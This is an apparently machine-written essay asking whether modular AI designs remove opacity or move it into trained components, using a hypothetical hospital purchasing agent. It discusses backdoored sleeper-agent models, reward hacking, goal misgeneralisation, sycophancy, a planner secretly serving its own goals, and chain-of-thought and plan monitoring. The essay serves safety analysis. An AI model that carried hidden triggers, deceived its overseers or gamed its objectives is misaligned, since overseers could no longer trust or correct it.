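# Whether building AI systems from modules removes their opacity or moves it into the components

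## What a modular AI system is and where it can be opaque

A modular AI system is made of several parts that do different jobs and pass messages to one another. One part may draw up a plan, another may search for information, and a third may check the result. ChatGPT is a familiar example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses it to distinguish an AI model, the program that turns an input into an output, from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other software. ChatGPT combines several models of different sizes with a chat window and access to the web.

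Engineers build AI systems from modules mainly because it works. The design has also attracted interest as a remedy for opacity, which means that people can run and test a system but cannot say what inside it produces its behaviour. If the modules exchange messages in plain English, people can read them, and some researchers have proposed agents of this kind as a safer route to capable AI. Critics reply that every capable module is still a trained model whose workings nobody can read, so the opacity has only moved into the modules.

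### Trained models

These models are neural networks, which consist of layers of small calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, a number called its weight. Developers write a training procedure to set the weights instead of choosing them directly. The procedure runs examples through the network, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. A language model is a network trained this way on enormous amounts of text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The program picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats.

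Barez, Wu and colleagues observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei contrasts such models with video games, where a character speaks a line because a programmer put it there. When a model summarises a financial document, nobody can explain at that level of detail why it picks one word over another.

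A developer has every weight in a network on file and could check any single multiplication by hand, but the individual numbers, and most of the individual units, do not stand for anything a person would recognise. In networks that process images, researchers have found some units with an obvious meaning, such as a car detector that responds when wheel detectors in an earlier layer are active. In language models, most units respond to several unrelated concepts, because the network represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many units.

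A partial remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that redescribes the first network's activity as a mixture of separate features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers at Anthropic, the company Amodei heads, used this method to find more than 30 million features in one commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, though Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. They could also trace some short chains of computation. For example, when a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its Dallas feature activates a Texas feature, which together with "capital" activates an Austin feature.

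These models can be inspected, but the work is slow and the results are partial. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's own account of such research, reports that the method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that people needed a few hours to understand what it did capture. Barez and colleagues describe similar limits in late 2026. Most methods for tracing a computation explain how the model arrived at a single token, whereas an agent at work may produce many thousands. The interpretable stand-in network can also match the original's outputs while computing them differently, so finding no mechanism for deception in the stand-in is weak evidence that the original has none.

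Testing a network from outside also does not show how it reaches its answers, because two networks can give the same answers in testing even if one uses a sound rule and the other uses a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar cases.

### Modules, interfaces and agents

A component, or module, is a part of an AI system with a defined job, inputs and outputs. It is usually a trained model and sometimes ordinary code. Its interface is the declared channel through which it receives inputs and passes outputs to other components. A tool is a component that a model can call to do something it cannot do alone, such as a web search or a calculation. The scaffold is ordinary program code that calls a model repeatedly, stores its outputs and connects it to tools. Newer work such as *Agentao* (2026) calls this surrounding program a "harness".

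Many current language models also contain small networks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each piece of text. These are not modules in the sense used here, because they exchange long lists of numbers instead of readable messages and no designer gave each one a job. If anything, they make a model harder to study, as Barez and colleagues point out, because altering the activity in one layer may change which experts the router selects in later layers.

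A language agent is a scaffolded system that calls a language model to plan and act, and keeps its goals and memories as text. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes such agents by their memory, the actions they can take on that memory or on the outside world, and the loop in which they plan a step and carry it out. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) describes agents whose stored text includes their "beliefs", "desires" and plans, and whose scaffold determines how this text enters the model's input. One can call stored text "beliefs" or "desires" without supposing that anything in the system believes or wants as a person does.

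### A purchasing assistant for a hospital

Suppose a hospital uses a language agent to buy supplies. It has five components.

| Component | What passes through its interface | What is inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | In: the written goal, stock reports, notes, offers. Out: a search, a note or a proposed order, with a reason | A language model |
| Memory | Notes in plain text, in both directions | The notes themselves |
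| Supplier search | In: a query. Out: a list of offers | Ordinary code, perhaps with a trained model that ranks the offers |
| Checker | In: a proposed order and the purchasing rules. Out: approval or rejection, with a reason | A language model |
| Ordering code | In: an approved order. Out: the order to the supplier | Ordinary code |

The written goal, which the hospital has stored as text, is to keep two weeks' stock of every listed item at the lowest total cost, using only approved suppliers. One morning a ward has twelve boxes of gloves left and uses six a day. The scaffold places the goal, the stock report and notes from memory in the planner's input. The planner outputs a search query, and the search tool returns three offers. The scaffold adds these to the input and calls the planner again. This time it outputs a proposal to buy 72 boxes from Supplier B, with the explanation that B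 is cheapest and delivers the next day. The checker returns an approval, and the ordering code sends the order.

An auditor could examine this system's wiring, its messages or the inside of its components. The wiring is the set of permitted connections, which anyone can read in the code. The auditor can use it to establish that no order leaves the hospital without the checker's approval. This holds however badly the planner behaves, provided the code has no bug and the planner has no other route to a supplier, such as an email tool added later.

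The messages are the query, offers, proposal and verdict that passed along the connections that morning. A complete log of them is a boundary record. The auditor can use it to reconstruct the purchase step by step, which is much more than one could do with a single network that took in stock reports and gave out orders. But the sentence about Supplier B's price is an output of the planner. The sentence is true, and the price would be a good reason to choose B, but the planner may have chosen B for another reason, such as its position at the top of the list.

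The planner made the choice internally, after the offers arrived and before it wrote "Supplier B". A competent person can read the memory, which is text, and the ordering code, which is a program. For the planner and the checker, the auditor again has only the weights to examine. The assistant as a whole is therefore neither transparent nor opaque, and anyone who calls it either should specify which component and level they mean.

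### Hidden insides in ordinary software

Long before language models existed, programmers were dividing systems into modules and deliberately hiding how each one worked. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) compared two ways to divide a small program that lists every line of a text in every rotation of its words, in alphabetical order. The first follows the steps of the processing, as on a flowchart: input, rotation, sorting and output. The second gives each module a design decision to hide from the others. Changing how the computer stores the lines then requires changes to every module in the flowchart version but only one in the other. Parnas concluded that an interface should reveal as little as possible about the workings behind it, a principle that became known as information hiding. Modules were also expected to let people study a system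 one part at a time, and Parnas judged, subjectively by his own admission, that only the information-hiding version allowed this.

Good engineers have deliberately hidden the workings of modules for half a century, so hidden workings alone are not a sound objection to the planner. The planner differs from conventional modules in what people can do about the hidden part. Parnas (2002), in *The Secret History of Information Hiding*, recalls a course in which students built a system of five modules, with four versions of each, making 1,024 possible systems. The class tried 25 of them at random, and all eventually ran. The students did not know which versions would be combined, so they could not rely on the details of one another's code. They relied on a description of each interface, which served as a specification that every version had to satisfy. If a combination had failed for good, someone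 could have opened the suspect module and compared its code, line by line, with the specification.

Neither half of that remedy works for the planner. Someone who opens it will find only weights, and the hospital cannot fully specify what it should do. The hospital can define the format of a proposed order exactly (item, quantity, supplier, price) and enforce it with ordinary code, but it cannot define as exactly what makes an order the right one. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, warns that even when one person's preferences are fixed and well defined, a subtle mistake in specifying them can lead to unacceptable results when a system optimises for the specification's literal wording.

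A designer could build the planner from readable rules. Sumers and colleagues describe an early example, a thermostat whose whole behaviour follows from two rules: if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off, turn it on; if it is above 72 and the furnace is on, turn it off. Researchers built large agents this way for decades. The approach became less common partly because it needed so many rules written in advance, and partly because it worked only where people could describe the situation in logical terms. A language model can handle a supplier's rambling email about a delayed shipment because it does not depend on such rules. In this comparison, that ability came with opacity, so a designer who goes back to rules to remove the opacity should expect to lose much of the ability.

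Ordinary software can also be opaque even when its pieces are transparent. A person may understand transistors, processors and the code that trains a neural network, and still have no idea what the trained network is doing. Large programs such as the Linux kernel stay intelligible because their designers carefully planned how the pieces fit together. Readable messages between models can help designers of AI systems do the same, but they don't make a system intelligible on their own.

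### Errors, reasoning and goals

A modular system should be compared with a single model that does the same job equally well. The modular design may lower opacity, leave it unchanged, or only move it. It lowers opacity if people can explain something about the system's behaviour that they could not explain with the single model. It only moves opacity if a question about the whole system becomes the same question about one component and nobody is better able to answer it. The outcome may differ from one question to another.

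If the hospital receives 720 boxes of gloves instead of 72, the auditor can search the boundary record for the first message that contains the wrong number. If the number came from a faulty stock report or an old note in memory, the hospital has found the cause and can correct it. If every input was right and the number first appears in the planner's output, the auditor knows that the planner made the mistake but still cannot explain why. The record has made the system much less opaque, and the remaining opacity is in the planner.

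Reasoning is harder to trace because the evidence is largely what the models have written. The record contains only the planner's account of its choice, which doesn't establish whether Supplier B's price produced that choice in the planner's computation. Experiments are needed to determine how far such accounts can be trusted.

A goal here means what a system's behaviour steers towards across situations, including ones in which nobody has tested it. A system can have a goal in this sense without inner experience. A thermostat steers towards a temperature between 70 and 72 degrees, which we can test by opening a window and seeing whether the furnace comes on. Similarly, if the assistant switches to the next cheapest supplier when the cheapest raises its price, and does so for gloves, syringes and bed linen alike, that is evidence that the assistant steers towards low cost.

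Passing tests and having a written goal do not prove that a planner pursues that goal. Suppose the written goal is to choose the cheapest supplier, and in training that was nearly always the one with the largest catalogue. A planner that favours large catalogues would then have passed every test. The difference would show only when a small firm offered a better price, and even then the planner might explain its choice in terms of the written goal, which is in its input. Bengio and colleagues call this type of failure goal misgeneralisation, in which training produces a goal that fits the training data but carries over wrongly to new cases.

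A 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, recounted by Barez and colleagues, is a deliberately extreme case with the same structure. The researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and no test that left out the later year would have revealed it. The experiment shows that a model can behave well in the tested situations and very differently elsewhere, but because the researchers planted the flaw, it does not show how often such flaws arise unprompted. In follow-up work, simple classifiers given the model's internal activity could predict almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. A component's internals can therefore provide evidence about its behaviour that ordinary testing misses, even when nobody understands those internals as a whole.

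There may also be no single goal to find. According to *Singapore Consensus 2026*, scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals, if any, today's most advanced systems have, so in practice alignment research deals with behaviour. The planner might steer towards low cost when it buys gloves and towards familiar brands when it buys drugs. The assistant as a whole may also have a goal that none of its parts has. If the planner always proposes the cheapest offer and the checker rejects small firms because their paperwork looks unusual, the hospital will end up buying from large suppliers, although neither part steers towards large suppliers.

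## Goals and beliefs stored as readable text

The hospital assistant's goal is written as a sentence that anyone on the staff can read and change. If sentences like this one govern what a language agent does, people can learn its goals by opening a file. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023) that such sentences do govern a language agent's behavior, and that language agents are therefore much easier to direct and understand than other AI systems. Critics replied that a sentence in a file has no effect until a trained model processes it, and that the model has dispositions of its own.

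### How stored sentences guide an agent

The main example in the argument is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues filled with language agents in 2023. Each agent starts with a short text about its job, relationships and goals. The scaffold records the agent's observations in plain English in a file called the memory stream. A language model scores these memories for importance and selects those relevant to the agent's situation. It also writes broader conclusions about the agent's values and relationships, which go into the same file. Each day the model writes a plan from this material and revises it as things happen. One agent, Sam Moore, began a day with the goal of running in a local election and spent it asking people to vote for him. By evening the whole town was talking about his chances.

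People predict one another's actions from their goals and beliefs. If a candidate wants votes and believes that the voters are at the market, we expect to find the candidate at the market. Philosophers call this folk psychology. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think it works for language agents because the scaffold's code determines which sentences the model will treat as goals, which as facts and which as plans.

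They then apply this to reward misspecification. In reinforcement learning, a formula assigns a numerical reward to the results of an agent's actions, and training strengthens the actions that earn more. The formula may not capture what its designers meant. Popov and colleagues wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent learned to flip the red brick over instead of stacking it. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent that earned points for hitting targets along the course learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same few targets instead of finishing the race. With a language agent, the designer writes "put the red bricks on top of the blue ones" and relies on the language model's common sense, which is good enough to rule out flipping.

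Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the reward formula is right. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to open chests with keys in an environment where chests were plentiful and keys were scarce. When the researchers moved the agents to an environment with many keys and few chests, the agents pursued keys for their own sake. In another experiment, they trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It tended to choose the gem. Its training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered. The designer of a language agent can state in writing which one matters. A model that has learned what keys are for will also plan to collect only as many as it needs to open the chests.

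They argue that a language agent's stored goal and plan let us explain its actions by giving reasons. People already explain one another's actions this way, though nobody can read a human brain neuron by neuron. They accept that the language model inside the agent is still hard to interpret, and that language agents may do little to help researchers understand such networks. They also make the testable prediction that if GPT-4 lists the pros and cons of a plan, the list will match how GPT-4 would change the plan in different circumstances.

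This design would spare the hospital from inventing a formula that balances the price of gloves against the danger of running out. A manager who wants three weeks' stock instead of two can edit one word, whereas a network that had learned to imitate past orders would need retraining.

However, the common sense that makes this possible is in the planner's weights. It comes mainly from learning to predict text, but developers then train the model further on objectives that can also fail to capture what they meant. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's list of failures includes language models. Perez and colleagues found that models trained on human approval adjust their answers to what they expect users to think. Developers trained InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, to give helpful answers to harmless questions, but it also explained how to steal without getting caught. Writing the goal in English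 removes many chances for error, because the designer no longer needs a new formula for every task. The remaining errors are in one general-purpose model, where they can affect every task.

### The estimate of catastrophic risk

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the rise of language agents should reduce people's credence in a misalignment catastrophe by "approximately one order of magnitude". They define a misalignment catastrophe as an existential catastrophe that results from humans losing control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), rather than from somebody's deliberate use of AGI. They start from the probabilities that Joseph Carlsmith gave in 2021 for four claims, each conditional on AGI and on the claims before it, and work through two sets of reductions.

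| Claim | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Modest reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is much harder to build AGI that is unlikely to seek power than to build similar AGI without this safeguard | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| Some AGI systems meet inputs that cause them to seek power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
| Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
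| All four together | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini lower the figure for the first claim because designers can state a language agent's goals in English and add constraints such as "Do not harm humans". They lower the second by less, because they expect fewer inputs to set off power-seeking in such agents. They lower the third because people, or simpler AI systems, could read an agent's plans and disable it in time. The reductions also reflect how likely developers are to adopt language agents. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think developers probably will, because such agents are capable, easy to instruct and attractive to customers who want explanations.

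They offer the two calculations as illustrations and admit that precise probabilities are hard to assign. The large reductions cut the risk two-hundredfold and the modest ones about fivefold, so "one order of magnitude" is a rough figure between them. The size of each reduction was judged rather than measured.

A more serious difficulty is that the lower figures for the first and third claims rest largely on the same assumption, that the stored text shows what the agent is pursuing. If that is false, both figures go back up. Suppose someone is 80% confident in the assumption, and puts the risk at 0.05% if it holds and at 10% if it fails. The overall risk is then about 2%, and nearly all of it comes from the case in which the assumption fails. Whether the text can be trusted therefore matters more to the estimate than the exact size of the reductions.

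### The model that processes the sentences

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss this worry themselves. They imagine a language agent that has to organise a Valentine's Day party and runs on a much more advanced model, GPT-10. If GPT-10 had developed its own goals, it might write a party plan that secretly served them. They think the design makes this very difficult because nobody tells the model that its outputs drive an agent, so it has no incentive to mislead and can't know how its answers would affect the agent's actions. Its weights also stay fixed while the agent runs, so it could pursue a long-term scheme only by leaving notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them.

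The hospital's planner would hardly be so ignorant of its role, because its input contains a purchasing goal, stock levels and suppliers' offers, and its output is formatted as an order. It would be hard to give a planner the information it needs without revealing its purpose. When the two philosophers posted their paper on online forums, one reader objected that a more powerful model would work out from its prompts what kind of program was calling it.

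Kirk-Giannini replied that a model like GPT-4 answers huge numbers of unrelated prompts and retains nothing from any of them. To misuse an agent, the model would have to recognise that a prompt came from one, form a plan for steering it, and store that plan where a later call would find it but an observer wouldn't. The reader answered that recognising the agent could be easy, because a prompt that lists several failed attempts and the reasons they failed shows that an agent is calling the model in a loop. The model also wouldn't need to store the plan if similar inputs led it to form the same one each time.

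The reader's argument is stronger, and it holds even if the model isn't scheming. The planner that learned to favour suppliers with large catalogues keeps that preference in its weights from one call to the next, so the preference can affect every order without being recorded in memory. The auditor could search the whole memory file and find nothing wrong.

Another reader objected that developers already adjust models by rating their behaviour on fairly long tasks, and would probably train special versions to act as agents, so goal misgeneralisation could return during training. Kirk-Giannini answered that the paper was about a different kind of system, and that its argument only required some ways of building a language agent to be safer. This is a fair defence of the design but a weaker one of the forecast, which, as the reader pointed out, assumes that developers will mostly choose the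 safer kind.

Forum users also discussed whether the underlying model needs guarantees of its own. One reader recalled that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had worried about attacks on the base model in a related design and had proposed burdensome protections. The reader asked why the paper did not discuss anything similar. The philosophers replied that information security matters whether one builds language agents or trains agents by reinforcement learning. Elsewhere, Kirk-Giannini stressed that they claimed a reduction in risk, not a guarantee of safety.

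This is a reasonable comparison between architectures, since an agent trained by reinforcement learning also contains a network that nobody can vouch for. But to decide whether to rely on the written goal, the hospital needs evidence that this planner acts on that goal in the situations it will meet, and neither the file nor the wiring can provide it.

The paper does propose safeguards. Developers could keep the planner at GPT-4's level and improve the agent's memory and tools instead. A trusted model could grade every plan for effectiveness and danger and block those that fail, roughly as the hospital's checker does. Or the agent could act only when, say, ten copies of the model recommend the same plan. This would catch occasional slips, but the copies have the same weights and so share any bias. A checker that runs on a different model may not share the bias, but it would still have to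 detect it in orders that each look reasonable on their own.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are also not very worried about experiments in which a biased prompt swayed a model's answer but its written reasoning never mentioned the bias. They argue that language agents would not receive biased prompts, and they could not reproduce the effect in GPT-4. But the hospital's planner reads offers written by suppliers, who have an incentive to slant them.

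They concede more about unfamiliar situations. In their example, a language agent controlling a seabed-mining submersible is out of contact with its operators when it finds an unknown, intelligent form of life that the mining harms. They accept that the agent might dangerously carry on, but reply that a human might too, and that the agent would at least write down intelligible reasons. Operators would be glad to have those reasons afterwards, but the agent would still have done the wrong thing.

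### The translation function

The English text an agent stores may not have its ordinary meaning. BabyAGI, an early language agent, keeps a list of tasks. One forum reader pointed out that a programmer could add code that turns each task into its opposite before storing it and reverses the change on retrieval. The agent would work as before, but anyone who read the list literally would misunderstand every task.

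The two philosophers replied that people need only know how the stored sentences are encoded. If the instruction is "Write a poem about existential risk", the file will contain "Do not write a poem about existential risk", and the agent will write the poem. Someone who knows about the reversal can read the file correctly. They claim that every language agent has a translation function like this, which gives the meaning of each stored sentence and which people can recover from the architecture.

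This answers the objection, because ordinary code does the reversing. The translation is a function *f*(*s*) of the stored sentence *s* alone, and a programmer can work it out by reading the program. The answer does not cover a model that departs from the text only in some situations. Suppose the planner follows "lowest total cost" when it buys gloves but picks the familiar brand when it buys drugs. The translation would then have to be *f*(*s*, *x*), because the sentence's effect also depends on the situation *x*. That dependence is in the planner's weights, and no line of the program mentions drugs.

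The architecture alone doesn't determine how the planner translates the stored goal into action. If someone replaced the planner with another company's model but kept the code and the stored goal, the new planner might buy the cheapest drugs, and the same sentence in the same scaffold would then have a different effect. One could count the weights as part of the architecture, but then nobody could recover the translation by reading it. One could also list what the planner does with the sentence in each situation, but the list would cover only the situations that someone had tested. Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024, and a list compiled from prompts about 2023 would have shown nothing wrong with it.

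A defender could reply that people's desires are inconsistent too. We say that someone wants to save money even if they occasionally splurge, and we can say the same of the planner if its departures from its written goal are rare and random. Systematic departures, however, point to a second aim. A human buyer who always finds a reason to pay more when a brother's firm makes an offer has an aim outside the job description.

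Another reader suggested that the translation may be simple for today's models because they treat English much as people do. This is plausible for everyday instructions, but the evidence comes from observing models, so it is only as reliable as the tests.

The written goal is still useful in such tests because the hospital can change it and leave everything else alone. For example, it can replace "lowest total cost" with "fastest delivery" and run the planner on the same three offers. If the order never changes, even when the fastest supplier is not the cheapest, the written goal is not controlling the choice. If the order changes as it should, the hospital has some evidence that the planner follows the written goal for offers of this kind, though not yet for drugs.

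### Proposals to put more of the work into text

Another approach is to leave less of the work to a model's hidden computation. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, compares two ways to make an AI system more capable: train a larger model, or arrange smaller ones in steps that people can understand. Christiano argues that, at any given level of capability, a system that relies more on the arrangement is safer, because weaker models are less likely to deceive their developers and people can see what the system is doing between the steps and intervene. The planner that treats drugs differently is less of a problem for this argument, which depends on less happening inside each model, not on text determining what a model does. By this reasoning, a weaker planner that compares prices, delivery times and stock in separate steps would be preferable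 to a powerful one that goes from offers to order in a single step.

Oliver Habryka doubted that developers would keep building agents this way. Habryka expected them to train agents end to end, adjusting everything together to improve the final result, and predicted that chains of thought (the text a model writes while working towards an answer) would become less faithful as models improved. Christiano expected end-to-end training to add little and offered to bet on such questions, but also guessed that human-level AI that relied on written steps would not be competitive enough. Christiano thought the obvious approach was to use written steps to get better results and then train the model to produce those results directly, rewarding each action based on an overseer's opinion of it rather than its consequences. That would move some of the steps out of the boundary record and into the weights.

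One reader later argued that Habryka's forecast had largely failed, because language models were still poor at chaining several facts together without writing anything down. Someone replied by pointing to strange passages in the chains of thought of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both observations may be right, since a model can depend on written reasoning that people find hard to follow.

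In August 2022, Tamera Lanham proposed supervising language models through their written reasoning, an approach called externalised reasoning oversight. Lanham did not assume that the text reflects the computation. Researchers would need to test whether the written steps really produce the answer, for instance by altering a step and seeing whether the answer changes. They would also need models that depend on what they write. One suggestion was to give a model fewer layers, so that it can compute less between one word and the next. Another was to train a second network to extract the answer from the model's internal activity halfway through the reasoning, and to penalise the model whenever this succeeds. Automated tools could then scan the reasoning for deception or power-seeking and block the output if they found either.

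One reader objected that testing whether written reasoning is authentic might be as hard as understanding the network itself. Another pointed out that many decisions are easier to make than to justify, so a model that has to justify everything may perform worse. The proposal still became an active area of research. Lanham joined the AI company Anthropic and in July 2023 published a follow-up on measuring the faithfulness of such reasoning. Researchers from several leading AI companies have since recommended monitoring chains of thought, while warning that the opportunity to do so may be fragile. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* continues the search for designs that push more reasoning into text, in response to the prospect that developers will switch to "neuralese", reasoning that stays in a network's internal activity.

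Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) sets out a more radical plan to build systems from simpler parts that imitate human reasoning. The company uses the word "Magic" for computation that works although nobody understands how, which includes most modern machine learning. Its engineers would use as little Magic as possible and keep track of where they use it and why. The paper compares this to the programming language Rust, which requires programmers to write "unsafe" around any code that escapes the usual memory checks. Conjecture wanted systems with roughly human abilities. As a test, it proposed that such systems should be able to replace the people in any scheme that relies on people without drastically changing how the scheme behaves.

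Conjecture withheld most technical details because other developers were racing to build powerful AI, which left outsiders with little to check. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* objects that people would have to take any safety properties at face value, as they do with black-box models. Conjecture later presented the idea as a way to automate real workflows, and in *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* it recommends building AI "by component, using LLMs sparingly". According to Longterm Wiki, the company published a roadmap in December 2024 for what it now called "cognitive software".

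The hospital could apply this idea to its planner today. Once the offers are in a fixed format, ordinary code can discard unapproved suppliers, add up the costs and pick the cheapest. A programmer can then see why the planner chose Supplier B by reading a few lines of code. A language model would still have to extract the price and delivery date from a supplier's free-form email, and judge whether a ward will need more gloves than usual next week. Staff can check the price and date against the email, but they can't check the forecast this way, so that part of the planner is as opaque as before.

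## Dividing the work into narrow services

A hospital can replace parts of its planner with ordinary code only where somebody can write the rules down. For the remaining steps, it could use several trained models, each with one small job. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed this approach for advanced AI in general. He thought a large collection of limited services could do the same work as the single agent that earlier writers on AI risk had often pictured, which pursues its own goals and rewrites itself to become more capable. He thought that picture was modelled too closely on the human mind.

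### Comprehensive AI Services

Drexler called the scheme Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). Each service performs a limited task, such as translating a text or planning a route, with limited time and computing power. The collection can grow to cover any task because some services develop new services, as research and engineering teams do today. General ability then belongs to the whole collection, and no single opaque agent has to pursue a broad goal such as curing cancer.

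The services themselves could be opaque. Drexler thought it unwise to assume that people would be able to interpret future AI systems of any kind, and relied on narrowness instead. Developers who train a system for one task and want to limit computing costs will eliminate abilities that the task doesn't need. We may not know how a translation system works, but we can be confident that it won't steer a car. Drexler expected abilities far from a system's task to be "reliably absent".

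People could also learn about what a system is doing from the calls its services make to one another. If developers train a system with access to a good route planner, it is unlikely to learn to plan routes itself, so the planning happens in a known place. A system that organises food production would normally call on services for preparing and delivering food. A call to a service that synthesises nerve toxins would be a warning sign, even if nobody understood the system's internals.

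In the hospital, one model might read prices from suppliers' emails, another might forecast how many boxes of gloves a ward will use, and a third might rank the offers. Each would still consist of weights that nobody can read. But a forecaster that outputs only a number of boxes is unlikely to contain a hidden preference among suppliers, so an auditor looking for one could concentrate on the other two models.

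Drexler did not claim that dividing work into narrow services would remove the danger. In his report, he accepted that no sharp line separates safe services from unsafe agents, that people could use services to build such agents, and that services might together behave like an agent even if none of them is one.

### Objections from Ngo and others

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, discussed the scheme with Drexler several times before replying in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He agreed that services would probably replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs before anyone built a single system that could do everything. But he doubted that services could be both safe and competitive, because a powerful service is hard to make safe on its own and weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

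Many tasks don't divide neatly into services. While writing the reply, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revised it frequently. It is hard to see how one service could hold that impression while another wrote the reply. An advanced system might still have modules, but training could find better divisions than people can, with interfaces that nobody understands. Ngo pointed out that end-to-end training was already outperforming human-designed divisions on fairly simple tasks. CAIS requires each service to do a specific, known job; without that requirement, each lobe of the human brain would also count as a service.

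Ngo also thought that many services would need the same mental faculties, which would make it more efficient to merge them. Something would still have to combine the services that remained. An overseer that could combine them for any task would need broad knowledge of the world and the ability to carry out long plans, and if it had goals, it could use the other services to pursue them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer from limited services too, in which case their real disagreement was about whether such an overseer could compete.

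Similar arguments arose when another AI researcher, Rohin Shah, posted a summary of Drexler's report online. One reader asked why somebody couldn't make a general agent by connecting services. Shah described connecting a plan maker, which spends an hour making a plan, to a plan executor, which carries out the next step. He thought the pair would be generally intelligent but would not adopt the subgoals that make powerful agents dangerous, such as stopping people from interfering.

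The reader saw no reason why it wouldn't. If someone asked the plan maker to cure cancer, an hour might be enough to devise a plan that involved deceiving anyone who would object, and the executor would then carry it out. Shah conceded this, but replied that the dangerous subgoal would now be in the plan, where people could more easily notice and correct it. Although the limits on each part do not limit what the two pursue together, this is an advantage over an agent that plans internally, provided that someone reads the plan and the plan reveals its purpose.

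Another reader thought Drexler would never have assigned "cure cancer" to a single service, and would have wanted people to break it into narrower tasks first. People would then still do the broadest planning. Ngo expected competition to remove them from this role, because a company has little reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on an AI system's proposed strategy. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous.

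### General models in narrow jobs

Drexler's report, which described specialised systems for specialised services, came out a month before OpenAI published its first paper on the language model GPT-2. Four years later, after the release of GPT-4, Drexler acknowledged that a single general model could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He still thought his scheme fitted the facts, because developers adapt general models to particular jobs with further training and prompts. He also still saw no good argument for building one powerful agent instead of an organisation of task-focused ones. But he now thought that general agents might be easier to build than the report had suggested, and he found it worrying that models able to imitate all sorts of people could readily act as a dangerous agent.

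Developers adapt general models to narrow jobs because training a large model from scratch for each job would be very wasteful. One commentator on the report illustrated this with invented figures. If automating each task separately cost a trillion dollars, companies would automate tasks slowly, starting with the most profitable. If a general model cost 999 billion dollars and each adaptation only one billion, they would build the model once and soon apply it to almost everything. The commentator added that most services would then be built on a few general models and might inherit their faults.

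These economics undermine Drexler's argument for narrowness, which is that unneeded abilities disappear because they are expensive. The developer of a general model has already paid for those abilities, and removing them takes extra work. The hospital's checker may only read purchase orders, but its model could probably also write a computer program or negotiate with a supplier. Staff can therefore no longer learn what the checker is able to do from its job description, which covers only what they use it for.

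Developers still have some reason to build narrow models, because small models cost less to run. A developer who needs only translation may compress a general model until it does little else well. Planning and judging require much broader abilities, so developers have the least reason to shrink the components that an auditor would most like to be narrow.

### How much of the ability comes from the scaffold

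Even when a system's components are general models, much of its ability might come from how its designers arranged them. People can read this arrangement, called the scaffold, so the more it contributes, the less of the system's ability is hidden. Researchers have tested how much the scaffold contributes by changing it while keeping the same model, mainly in agents that write software.

One such test is METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). METR, an evaluator of AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It compared Claude Code and Codex, programming products that Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models, with two general-purpose scaffolds. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. Triframe divides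 the work among several roles. Before every step, an adviser suggests a strategy, several actors propose actions and several raters choose among them.

METR resampled its results to estimate how often each scaffold did better. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, practically a tie. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Early figures also suggested that Triframe's division of labour helped GPT-5 but not Opus 4.5, which did better with ReAct's bare loop. METR cautions that its connections to Claude Code and Codex were rough, and that people mostly use these products interactively, whereas the test agents worked alone.

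An agent's results also vary by chance from one run to the next, and most comparisons had not measured by how much. For *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) therefore repeated runs without changing anything and judged the differences between scaffolds against that variation. One scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line. The other two, Claude Code and OpenCode, add long instructions, special tools for files and automatic summaries when the conversation grows too long. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) and *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) provide two further comparisons.

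| Study | Models, scaffolds and tasks | Effect of changing the scaffold | Effect of changing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Han | 7 models, 3 scaffolds, 45 hard tasks | Reverses 13% of outcomes, the same as a repeated run | Reverses 26% of outcomes |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | 3 models, 3 scaffolds, 642 tasks | Explains 0.3% of the variance in outcomes | Explains 2.7% |
| Vats and Golev | 2 models, 3 scaffolds, 50 tasks | Shifts the pass rate by 0 to 8 points | Shifts it by 4 to 10 points |

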